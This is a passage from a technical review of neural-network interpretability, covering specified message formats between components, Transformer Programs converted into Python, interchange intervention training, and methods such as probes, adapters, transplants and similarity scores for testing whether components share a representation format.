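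Bagheri applied the anchor loss to none, one, three or all four of the factors, but trained every network to answer questions about all four. The experiment used four separate populations of networks and varied which factors the specification covered and where the factors appeared in the input. Before any transplant, Bagheri checked that each network could do the task and use its own packets. Two of the 40 networks with no specified factors failed, and all the others passed.

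| Factors specified | Transplants, specified factors | Transplants, omitted factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.8% |
| One | 96.0% | 24.8% |
| Three | 95.3% | 25.6% |
| All four | 99.2% | – |

With three factors specified, recipients could read those three from another network's packet, but on the fourth they did hardly better than guessing.

The packets still contained information about the fourth factor. Bagheri trained probes on each network's packets, and the probes recovered all four factors almost perfectly from that network. When Bagheri applied the probes unchanged to other networks, they were still right every time about the specified factors but only 25.3% of the time about the omitted one, because each network had encoded it differently.

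Unrelated codes would produce this score. If two networks each independently learn one of the 24 ways to assign four values to four codes, their assignments agree on one value in four on average, so a recipient that uses its own assignment to read the other network's packets is right a quarter of the time.

The anchor loss penalised recoding any of the three specified factors but not the fourth. As in the first section, nothing in the loss pushed the networks to encode that fourth factor in the same way.

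Specifying a common format for some factors did little to produce agreement on the rest, even though all four matter equally to the task. Accuracy on omitted factors was only 0.8 percentage points higher when three factors were specified than when none were, which is less than the variation between populations. The same pattern held when Bagheri scrambled the packets' numbers with a nonlinear function. Specified factors then transferred about 92% of the time, and omitted ones stayed near chance.

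The published code for three factors therefore does not help anyone read the fourth, which they would have to work out separately in each network.

Bagheri's factors are unrelated, and the division might be less sharp for related ones. For example, the shared rotation head of Gygli and colleagues also made features partly interchangeable for recognising categories. A specification that covers only some of a set of related concepts might well lead networks to represent the others in a common format too.

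There is a rough parallel in much larger networks. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) tested five public image networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet. The networks had never trained together, but their outputs listed the same 1,000 categories in the same order. Ricci and colleagues used one network's vectors to search a collection that another had processed. Over all the pairings, including each network with itself, accuracy averaged 21.6% with internal features and 74.3% with vectors derived from the outputs. The shared list of categories was in effect a small specification, but it did not make the internal features of any two networks compatible. The comparison somewhat favors the outputs, because the networks were trained to get them right.

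### Packets that decode alike

Even where a specification covers a meaning, it may not cover everything in the packet that affects the recipient. In the task with four stored facts, each fact uses 16 numbers, but the published decoder extracts only 12 quantities from them, so some changes to the 16 numbers don't change the decoded meaning. As a simpler example, suppose a decoder reads only the first of two numbers. Then (5, 0.1) and (5, 3) both decode to 5, but a recipient that uses both numbers may respond to them differently.

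Bagheri altered the part of the packets that the decoder ignores, which accounts for about 1.5% of their squared size.

| Change to the ignored part | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0085 |
| Replaced with the same part of another network's packet for the same fact | 0.0084 |
| Removed | 0.0153 |
| Replaced with random numbers of the same size | 0.0266 |

The decoded meaning was almost identical in every row, but the error tripled in the last one. That error was still far below the 0.2995 for a wrong fact, so the recipients could use most of the information. They handled the variation that trained networks produce, but were less accurate on packets unlike any they had trained on.

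This matters for editing a network by writing packets by hand. In another retrieval task, recipients answered every problem correctly with packets from other networks, but only 93.75% with idealised packets that had a 1 for the right value and 0 elsewhere. Bagheri doesn't count these results as breaches of the contract, because nobody had established that the altered packets were valid. A stricter definition of validity could exclude them, but a person would then need to know more than the decoded meaning to write a working packet.

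### Exchanges between two image architectures

Bagheri also tested the approach on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The networks were ResNets and ConvNeXts, two image-processing designs. The sender turns a photograph into a packet of 128 numbers, and the recipient has to combine it with a query that arrives later. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always answering zero.

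In the first study, Bagheri trained ten ResNets and then ten ConvNeXts to the same specification, and compared each recipient's score with the score from a direct calculation on the sender's decoded packet. On average, ConvNeXts reading ResNet packets scored 0.021 below the direct calculation, and ResNets reading ConvNeXt packets scored 0.019 below it. Both averages were within the limit of 0.03 that Bagheri had set for them before training these networks, though at least one individual pair slightly exceeded it. Bagheri had examined a pilot pair before settling the final plan, and had used some of the test photographs in earlier work.

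A second study, with four networks of each design, tested whether a recipient does as well with packets from another network as with packets from its own. The table gives average scores.

| Packets from | Read by ResNets | Read by ConvNeXts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 0.388 (own packets) | 0.361 |
| ConvNeXts | 0.473 | 0.485 (own packets) |

ConvNeXts did worse with ResNet packets than with their own, while ResNets did better with ConvNeXt packets than with their own. This held for all 16 pairs in each direction.

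The scores depend much more on which design produced the packet than on which one read it. The simplest explanation is that ConvNeXts extract more useful information from a photograph and that most of it survives the exchange. Bagheri notes that this study can't separate the quality of the packets from the sensitivity of the recipients. However, in a smaller exploratory test with one new network of each design, scores also stayed close to what the sender achieved with its own packets.

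A shared format therefore lets engineers swap components, but it doesn't ensure that the replacement is as good as the original.

### What the specification leaves open

The contract does not specify how a network produces or uses a packet, so each network can recode its own activations. Networks can differ much more than this and still exchange packets. Bagheri trained 50 transformers and 50 gated recurrent units to the same specification. Gated recurrent units read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. The advantage was 0.832 when the recurrent networks read transformer packets and 0.790 when the transformers read recurrent packets. This is good evidence for a shared message format, but it is no evidence that the components work alike inside.

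All the evidence comes from small networks that one person trained with closely related methods. No outside group has yet built a network to one of these specifications. Bagheri didn't run a fair comparison with fixed-target methods or shared heads, so it isn't clear whether the anchor loss works better than either.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to know the meanings in advance. Every training example in these experiments had a label giving the packet's intended meaning. Nobody has such labels for most of what passes between the layers of a language model, and Bagheri leaves specifying meanings for large pretrained models to future work. Bagheri also concedes that an ordinary software interface may be better when people can state the whole message in symbols. The method is most useful for messages that people can label but can't easily write out in full, such as the contents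 of a photograph.

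## Transformers trained so that they can be converted into programs

Bagheri's specification covers only the packets, but a designer can also restrict the components to operations that a person could write as code. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained small transformers under such restrictions and then automatically converted each one into a Python program that computes the same function.

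Friedman and colleagues built on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Other researchers had already compiled hand-written RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues instead used gradient descent to learn the weights, then converted them into a program.

### Named variables and matching rules

In an ordinary transformer's residual stream, information from different layers overlaps. A Transformer Program divides the stream into named variables, each with its own block of numbers. Each variable takes one of k values, and its block has a 1 in the position for the current value and 0 elsewhere. Each component writes its result to a new block, so it can't overwrite a variable or blend two of them as the sum-and-difference code does.

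Each attention head learns which variable to use as its query, which as its key and which as its value, along with a rule that matches each possible query value to one key value. At each position, the head finds the nearest position whose key matches and copies the value from there. If nothing matches, it copies from the first token. Other heads count the matches instead of copying. Lookup tables replace the MLP blocks, and each table reads two variables and returns a new one.

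A model with two heads learned to complete sequences of letters and numbers. After "a1b2b2a" it should write 1, because 1 followed the earlier "a". The first head copies the previous token into a new variable:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Previous token | – | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head looks for a position whose previous token is the same as the current token, and copies the token it finds there. Slightly simplified, its code is:

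```python
def rule(current, previous):
    if current == "a": return previous == "a"
    if current == "b": return previous == "b"
    # and likewise for "c" and "d"

match = nearest(previous_tokens, tokens, rule)
answer = copy(match, tokens)
```

The token at position 7 is "a". Only position 2 has "a" as its previous token, so the head copies the 1.

Gradient descent can't make these choices directly because they are discrete, so during training each head reads a weighted mixture of the variables. The weights come from dividing the head's scores for the variables by a number called the temperature and applying the softmax function. If the scores for two variables are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 54% and 46% at a temperature of 3, and 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training and added random noise to the scores so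 that the model would sample different options. At the end, they kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

### A common syntax with private values

All heads in a Transformer Program have the same structure and differ only in which variables they read and which values they match. No other method in this report comes closer to producing components written in a language that people already know.

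Heads that copy values also preserve their meanings. A head that copies from the token variable outputs a token, and the conversion software can label it as one. But the values that lookup tables return have no fixed meaning. In a program that checks brackets, one table returns 13 when a closing bracket directly follows an opening bracket of the wrong type. In a program that counts symbols, a table returns 4 for a symbol that occurs only once. So a Python programmer can follow each rule immediately, but still has to work out what each table's values mean.

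For ordinary text, the model also has to learn how to represent words. It describes each word with several variables, each of which takes one of a few dozen values, and people can interpret a value by listing the words that share it. In one model, Australia, France, Spain and England share a value. Another value is harder to name because it covers "at" and "In" but also "Saturday" and "match".

### Accuracy and problem size

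Friedman and colleagues tested seven small algorithmic tasks, with at most 16 symbols in the bracket tasks and eight in the others. The programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of the tasks, 98.4% on a task about how many symbols share the same count, and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks. The difference grew with problem size, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, with 16 different symbols and sequences of up to 16 symbols.

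This difference seems to come from the difficulty of finding the right attention patterns through gradual changes, not from the restrictions. For reversing a sequence, Friedman and colleagues knew a correct program that fits within the restrictions, but training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set the attention heads' choices and the lookup table's inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third.

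On real text, the results were closer. The program had an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 76.1 for finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. In four text-classification tasks, the programs scored between 3 points below and 0.7 points above ordinary transformers. However, these were small transformers, each trained for one task, and counting words alone gives good results on some of the classification tasks.

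Per-token accuracy also hides many failures. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained Transformer Programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. The table gives the best program they found for each task before they changed the training examples.

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
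| Sharing the same count | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Addition, with letters marking each digit's place | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

The addition problems used numbers of at most two digits. Changing the training examples, adding attention heads and making other changes raised whole-answer accuracy on addition to 76.3%, which is still poor for such an easy task.

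Some of the loss comes from making the choices discrete. In one addition run, the model with soft choices solved 90.5% of problems, while the program extracted at the same point in the run got all the digits right in only 14.2%. The soft model evidently relied on mixtures of variables that no single choice could replace.

### Following a program of 2,000 lines

Friedman and colleagues support their claim that people can read the programs mostly by stepping through the code themselves with an ordinary debugger. One sorting program had about 300 lines, not counting the weights that combine the components' outputs into an answer. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to write 1 near the beginning. This rule is easy to understand, but it isn't a sorting algorithm, and the program combines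 many such rules. Friedman and colleagues concede that larger programs may be better understood as collections of readable parts than as single algorithms.

Their best programs ranged from 324 to 9,975 lines. Removing redundant code automatically reduced this to between 160 and 892 lines.

Lee and colleagues read a program's code to explain an error that a random sample of tests had missed. The program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, answered six when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example had needed one. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the right answer on all 335,922 inputs within the size limit.

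Ranking by frequency was much harder to follow. The programs had over 2,000 lines and 96 components each. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program wrote 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a head that had correctly counted four 4s. The last step multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the results to the scores for each possible symbol:

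| Contribution to the second position | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The head is readable and its output is correct, but its effect depends on weights that have no obvious meaning. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but couldn't recover the program's complete ranking method. With a common syntax, readers don't have to decode each component, but they still have to work out how 96 of them interact.

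### Shorter programs and algebraic formulas

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make the programs shorter and more accurate by changing how soft choices become discrete and giving the attention heads more flexible rules. Accuracy on ranking by frequency rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and a program for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, counting only active rules and operations. With 16 symbols and sequences of up to 16, accuracy was 87.6% on sorting but only 59.4% on reversing.

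These gains may not be reliable. The largest was on the task about shared counts, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, but Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.4% with the original method. Lee and colleagues found that results on this task vary widely between runs. They also tested their own version of the changes on ranking by frequency, where average accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

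Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, obtained much shorter programs by using plain numbers as variables. In their models, attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and tiny networks with two inputs do the arithmetic. After training, a search program looks for a formula that matches each tiny network. For deciding whether exactly one of two bits is 1, the extracted code was

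V3 = (V1 − 0.41) × (V0 − 0.41) × 3.57 − 0.61
output = −0.56 V3 + 0.17 V0 + 0.10 V2 + 0.07 V1

where V0 is the current bit and both V1 and V2 are copies of the previous one. Few people would recognise the task from this. But multiplying it out and rounding gives V0 + V1 − 2 × V0 × V1, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The code was in a familiar language all along, and it became readable only after someone simplified it.

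The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers but failed almost completely on one about motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules don't fit the available formulas, so we can't infer much from the score about harder problems. They also found that the design of the model affects which algorithm it learns. A model trained to output the larger of two numbers usually computed it by arithmetic, but when they removed the tiny networks, it learned to find the larger number by attention and copy it.

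### Converting ordinary transformers

Special restrictions may not be necessary if ordinary training sometimes produces transformers that implement simple programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in small transformers with the same general design as GPT-2.

The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the layers. For each attention head, it multiplies the weight matrices together to get tables, such as one that shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. These tables avoid private codes, because recoding a head's queries and keys together leaves their product unchanged.

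The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a text became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model trained on the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes whatever has little effect on the output and replaces complicated tables with simple standard ones where it can. Both programs shrank to three lines, which measure how common each character is and choose the most common one.

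Huang and colleagues counted a conversion as successful if the program matched the model's complete answer on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and also tested them on sequences of up to 150. The models that generalised to the longer sequences were the ones that converted well. Conversion succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model generalised, and on nine of 14 artificial languages. It failed on the other three tasks and on three of the languages, where no model generalised.

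The programs also shared some structure. A model that copied strings without repeated symbols used the same two steps as Friedman's letter-and-number program, finding the previous token and then looking for a match. The three models that checked brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep used variants of one algorithm, which compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far. Understanding one of these programs would therefore help a reader understand the others. But two of the three models gave opening and closing brackets different weights, which complicated their programs.

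These models had at most four layers, and each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks. They leave testing this to future work.

### Training a network to follow a diagram

In all these methods, training determines the algorithm. But a designer who already knows roughly how a task should be solved can train the network to solve it that way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this called interchange intervention training. The designer draws a causal diagram showing which intermediate results depend on which others, and assigns a group of activations to each result. Training then uses transplants, which other researchers in this report used only to test finished networks.

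For each step, the program takes two inputs, a base b and a source s. It runs the network on b but replaces the activations A, which the designer assigned to a variable V, with their values from s. It makes the same replacement in the diagram and penalises any difference between the answers:

loss = sum over b and s of ℓ( N(b) with A from N(s), C(b) with V from C(s) )

Here N is the network, C is the diagram and ℓ measures the difference between their outputs.

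Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both its inputs are 1. It computes two intermediate numbers and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1:

h₁ = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
h₂ = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. In the diagram, h₁ should stand for the first input alone and h₂ for the second. If (0, 1) is the base and (1, 0) is the source, transplanting h₁ from the source into the base gives the diagram a 1 from each input, so the diagram's output is "true". The network, however, adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95 and outputs "false". It relied on a little information about each input leaking into the other's number, which ordinary tests can't detect. Six of the 32 possible transplants gave wrong answers, and a single training step corrected all of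 them.

### Transplants between different parts of a network

In a larger experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain corners during training, and the test images used exactly these combinations. The network was ResNet18, a standard image network, and the designers assigned one quarter of an early layer to each digit.

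| Training | Correct answers on new combinations | Transplants that matched the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Transplants within the same corner | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Transplants between any corners | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Exchanging parts of the images instead | 90.9% | 92.0% |

Transplants between corners directly reward the network for using one message format in all four, which is the kind of sharing Ruthenis asked about. The network generalised only when it was trained with these transplants or with parts of the images exchanged. But the corners probably had much the same format already, because the early layers of an image network apply the same weights at every position in the image. The training may mainly have taught later layers to read all four corners the same way. That would also explain why exchanging parts of the images worked almost as well.

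The two methods differed more clearly in an experiment with BERT, a 12-layer language model. BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Exchanging phrases in the training sentences made its answers nearly perfect, but transplants seldom matched the diagram. With interchange intervention training, the answers were nearly perfect and transplants almost always matched the diagram, as long as the designers assigned the intermediate result to layer 6 or later.

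The method helped less in a third task, where a model had to turn commands into movements on a grid. On routes longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 10.2%, and to 25.8% when small classifiers also had to read the intermediate results from the assigned activations.

If the loss reaches zero, the diagram correctly predicts the effect of every transplant it covers. The designer then knows what the assigned activations represent, but not how, because the loss again doesn't specify the encoding. Two networks that follow the same diagram might therefore be unable to use each other's activations, unless training also included transplants between them.

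The basic method also lets the unassigned activations affect the answer. *InterpBench* (2024) uses a stricter version, which requires the output to stay the same when these activations are replaced. Researchers used it to train 85 small transformers to follow known circuits, and every transplant in their validation tests came out as predicted. They also trained a six-layer model to follow a simplified version of a circuit that others had proposed for GPT-2. This method works well for making test cases with known answers, but someone has to specify the circuit before training.

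More recent work applies the method to practical problems. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to help explain the decisions of classifiers that handle several kinds of data, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. According to the glucose study, assigning the same diagram to different parts of a network can change the results. Geiger and colleagues also found this with their image network, where assigning the digits to layers near the output didn't work. The designer therefore needs a good diagram and has to find where it fits in the network, largely by trial and error.

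## How to test whether components share a format

A designer who trains a network for a common format has to check whether the training worked. Suppose a recipient normally reads messages from component A, and we want to know whether component B uses the same format. There are five main tests:

1. Compare the activations of A and B on the same inputs.
2. Train a probe to read some information from A, then apply it unchanged to B.
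3. Fit an adapter from B's code to A's, and put B's translated message in place of A's.
4. Make the same transplant without an adapter.
5. Make it in a task where the recipient has to combine the message with information that arrives later.

The table gives the results we should usually expect in four cases.

| Test | Same code | Same code, but messages hold only a finished answer | B uses a rotated copy of A's code | B carries different information |
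|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score that ignores rotation | High | High | High | Can be high |
| A's probe | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Transplant with adapter | Works | Works | Works | Can work |
| Transplant without adapter | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Transplant with later information | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Similarity scores and changes of code

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two lists of numbers, and is 1 when the directions match. Comparing A's list directly with B's makes little sense if the two put the same quantities in different positions. Researchers therefore often measure how similar A's activations are for each pair of inputs, do the same for B, and compare the two sets of similarities. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score, works in much this way.

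Such a score can't detect a rotation, because rotating all of B's activations leaves the lengths and angles unchanged. The sum-and-difference code from the first section also preserves them once we divide it by √2, which turns 20 and 5 into about 17.7 and 10.6. If B used this code, CKA would give it a perfect score, but a recipient built for A's code would read B's 20 as 17.7.

Stretching can change a similarity score without changing what the network does. The lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second number in each by 10 lowers the similarity to 0.10, but the next layer can undo this by dividing its weight for that number by 10.

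*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured this effect in small trained networks by applying an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer and its inverse to the weights that read that layer. In a network for handwritten digits, all the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37% of the images a different nearest neighbour. Rescaling the activations before comparing them, so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the effect of stretching, but B's code could still be a rotation of A's.

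Spare neurons allow larger changes. A neuron whose output weights are zero, or a group of neurons whose outputs cancel, affects the activations but not the answers. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that, with one hidden layer and enough spare neurons, a ReLU network's pattern of similarities can be brought as close as we like to that of another ReLU network, even if the two compute different functions.

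This shows what is possible but not what training usually produces. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, all the networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible weights have the same pattern. Similarity scores may therefore be more trustworthy after training with weight decay. But two networks with the same pattern can still put the same quantity in different positions.

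Measurements of language models can also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examined an estimate of how many dimensions a model's activations use. A second score used this estimate to judge whether a text contained the evidence for an answer. The estimate depends on the coordinates because it compares the activations with a copy in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately. In one control, changing the coordinates altered the estimate for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the models' outputs stayed the same. Across five models, such changes reversed a median of 26% of the judgements. Rotation-invariant scores hardly changed.

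### Similar activations that don't work as messages

Two messages can have a very high cosine similarity and still differ in the part that matters. Suppose every message starts with 10, followed by 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". The messages (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but opposite meanings.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports that almost any two words had a similarity of about 1.000 when the average included the first token, which often has very large activations whatever the text says. CKA was also misleading, giving two trained models a score of about 0.01 in their middle layers but about 0.8 when the same models had random weights. A score based on nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18–0.30 compared with 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones.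 Untrained networks are therefore a useful control for any similarity score.

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) asked whether one language model could use another's activations if they matched its own closely enough. They fitted a linear adapter from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. The translated activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own, after rescaling to a standard length. Both models then read the same 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

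| Change to the larger model's activations | Replies containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own activations reinserted | 8.8% |
| Small amount of the translated activations added | 9.3% |
| Replaced with the translated activations | 0.3% |
| Replaced, with the usual length restored | 0.8% |
| Replaced with translations from other questions | 0.5% |
| Replaced with random numbers of the usual length | 0.0% |

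Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the damage didn't come from the insertion procedure. The adapter's output was about 80 times too short, but correcting the length hardly helped. The small gain in the third row could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a close match doesn't make activations interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that the adapter lost a useful message, because the smaller model may not have produced one. The larger model already had the whole question, and it did no better when it received ordinary text from the smaller model (8.3%).

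Cárdenas Piepereit avoided this difficulty by hiding the question from the recipient. Small neural networks, used as adapters, translated activations between three pairs of models. For each of 20 test questions, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether the translated activation was closer to the recipient's own activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19. This was true in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

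The recipient then completed the prompt "Answer:" with the translated activations inserted. Each pair had 30 trials, and a trial succeeded if the recipient's text matched the right question more closely than any of the other 19.

| Sender and recipient | Adapter's match | Text matched the right question | Control with another question's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
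| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The pair with the best match had no successful transplants. The one positive result comes from seven successes with only ten different questions, and it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Even the successful transplants conveyed little more than a topic. For example, after a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, the recipient wrote about how many legs animals have. The failures with Mistral might come from a poor choice of layer or from the compressed version of the model, so they don't show that its internal code is incompatible.

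Similarity does provide some evidence. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports 1,176 measurements in four models of how adding the direction for one behaviour affected another behaviour. The more similar two directions were, the more their effects tended to go the same way, with a correlation of 0.29. But the strength of the similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.04. Researchers can use similarity scores to decide which components to test further, but not as a substitute for the test.

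### What a probe adds

Applying a probe trained on A to B gives more direct evidence about format, because the probe usually fails if B uses a rotated version of A's code. If it fails, researchers should train a new probe on B. If the new probe works, B has the information but encodes it differently, as Bagheri found for factors that the specification left out.

A flexible probe can learn a task that the component itself doesn't perform, so it helps to use a simple probe and check that it can't learn arbitrary labels as well as the real ones.

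A successful probe still doesn't show that the recipient uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this as an open problem, since probes detect correlations, not causes. While Claude continued a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was readable in its internal state, but replacing it there with "French" did not change the language of the text.

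### Adapters that supply the answer

Transplants test whether the recipient uses a message, but a fitted adapter can create a match that didn't exist before. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify plain coloured images and another to recognise handwritten digits in shades of grey. They joined the first part of the colour network to the last part of the digit network with a linear adapter. They then assigned each colour one of the ten digits and trained only the adapter, on coloured images, so that the joined network would output the assigned digit.

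The combined network was right 100% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The coloured images contained no digits, so the adapter had learned to turn each colour into something the digit network would classify as the required digit. Smith and colleagues even got full compatibility when they replaced the colour network's activations with ten clusters of random numbers.

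The only step left for the recipient was to choose one of ten categories, and the adapter could make that choice for it. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that such misleading results arise because the usual method doesn't account for which changes in the input each model ignores. Here, the colour network could do its task without using shape, and the digit network without using colour.

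Fitting the adapter to the recipient's own activations, instead of to the right answers, gives it less opportunity to solve the task itself. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two methods. Zhang and Xin fitted their adapter to activations, which may be partly why their test was so much harder to pass.

Testing the adapter on unseen values is a stricter check, because an adapter that has learned arbitrary pairings for nine colours has no basis for translating a tenth. A failure doesn't prove that translation is impossible, though, and Marincat didn't conclude that from the adapters that failed.

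The test result also depends on the type of adapter. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that two sets of activations can look different under linear maps but equivalent under more flexible ones. Researchers should therefore start with the simplest adapter and report which one was needed.

### Direct transplants and their controls

The most direct test of a shared message format is to transplant a component without an adapter, though a good result still needs controls. Gygli and colleagues' recombination accuracy is a version of this test, but they adjusted the scale of the features.

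| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Reinsert the recipient's own packet | The insertion itself does the damage |
| Insert a packet with the wrong meaning | The recipient gets the answer from its own input |
| Give the recipient an altered problem and a packet for the original one | The same, with the recipient's own input now pointing to a different answer |
| Insert random numbers of the usual length | Any disturbance has the same effect |
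| Measure the recipient with its own packets | The recipient can't do the task in the first place |

The result of a transplant also needs to be compared with the recipient's own performance. A score of 60% is excellent if the recipient gets 62% with its own packets, but poor if it gets 99%. Bagheri therefore expressed the effect of a transplant as a share of the difference between the recipient's results on the original problem and the altered one.

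This share becomes unreliable when the difference is small. If the recipient gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 on the original problem and 0.28 on the altered one, a random change of 0.02 can move the share from 0 to 1. Bagheri therefore also reported the plain difference in probability between correct and mismatched packets.

Setting the standard for success before looking at the results helps researchers avoid counting a pair with a high average but one bad result as compatible. Marincat required a score of at least 0.90 in every test and at least 0.95 with the recipient's own packets. The score with mismatched packets had to be no higher than 0.11 or at least 0.30 below the score with matching ones.

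A direct transplant can succeed even if the recipient only copies a finished answer from the packet. A test can rule this out by requiring the recipient to use information that the sender never had, as Bagheri's addition task and Marincat's relay both did. A fitted adapter would weaken even this test, because it could turn red into 1 and let the recipient add to that.

None of these tests shows that people can read the format, since an unreadable common format passes them as easily as a readable one.

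### Whether decoding one component helps with the next

Components can pass every one of these tests and still work differently inside. Ruthenis's original argument suggests a test for internal structure, which is whether decoding one component reduces the work of decoding the next. We can express that work as the length of a description:

L(format) + sum of L(componentᵢ given format) < sum of L(componentᵢ)

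Here L(componentᵢ) is the number of bits in the shortest description from which a reader can predict what component i does, to some agreed accuracy. "Format" means whatever the components have in common, which can include their internal structure as well as their messages. The components share something worth learning if the left side is smaller. This test applies the minimum description length principle from statistics, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state, counting the bits needed to specify any details it leaves out.

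The figures below are invented. Each of 50 components takes 1,000 bits to describe separately, 300 for its messages and 700 for its internal workings.

| What the components share | Description of the format | Description of each component | Total for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| Message format only | 2,000 bits | 750 bits | 39,500 bits |
| Message format and internal structure | 5,000 bits | 300 bits | 20,000 bits |

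In the last row, learning the format takes 5,000 bits and saves 700 on each component, so it reduces the total once there are at least eight components. In the middle row, sharing only a message format saves about a fifth of the total. Messages and internal workings are worth describing separately because someone could otherwise mistake this saving for evidence that the components work alike.

If a person needs an adapter to read a component in the common format, the adapter counts as part of that component's description. This can make the description much longer. For a message of 1,000 numbers, a general rotation has 499,500 adjustable quantities, although a reader who cares about only a few concepts would need far fewer.

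No procedure can find the shortest description in every case, so researchers would have to compare the shortest ones they could find. They would need to put the same effort into both sides of the comparison, since the shared description might otherwise be shorter only because they had worked harder on it. The descriptions should also predict the components' behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

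Some methods from earlier sections already produce descriptions that researchers could measure, such as the code of Transformer Programs. Researchers could compress each component's code separately, then compress all of it together with the same software, and see how much smaller the combined file is than the separate files in total. Some of the saving would come from the Python syntax that all the programs share. Repeating the test on the same number of components from separately trained networks would show how much of the saving was specific to the original network.

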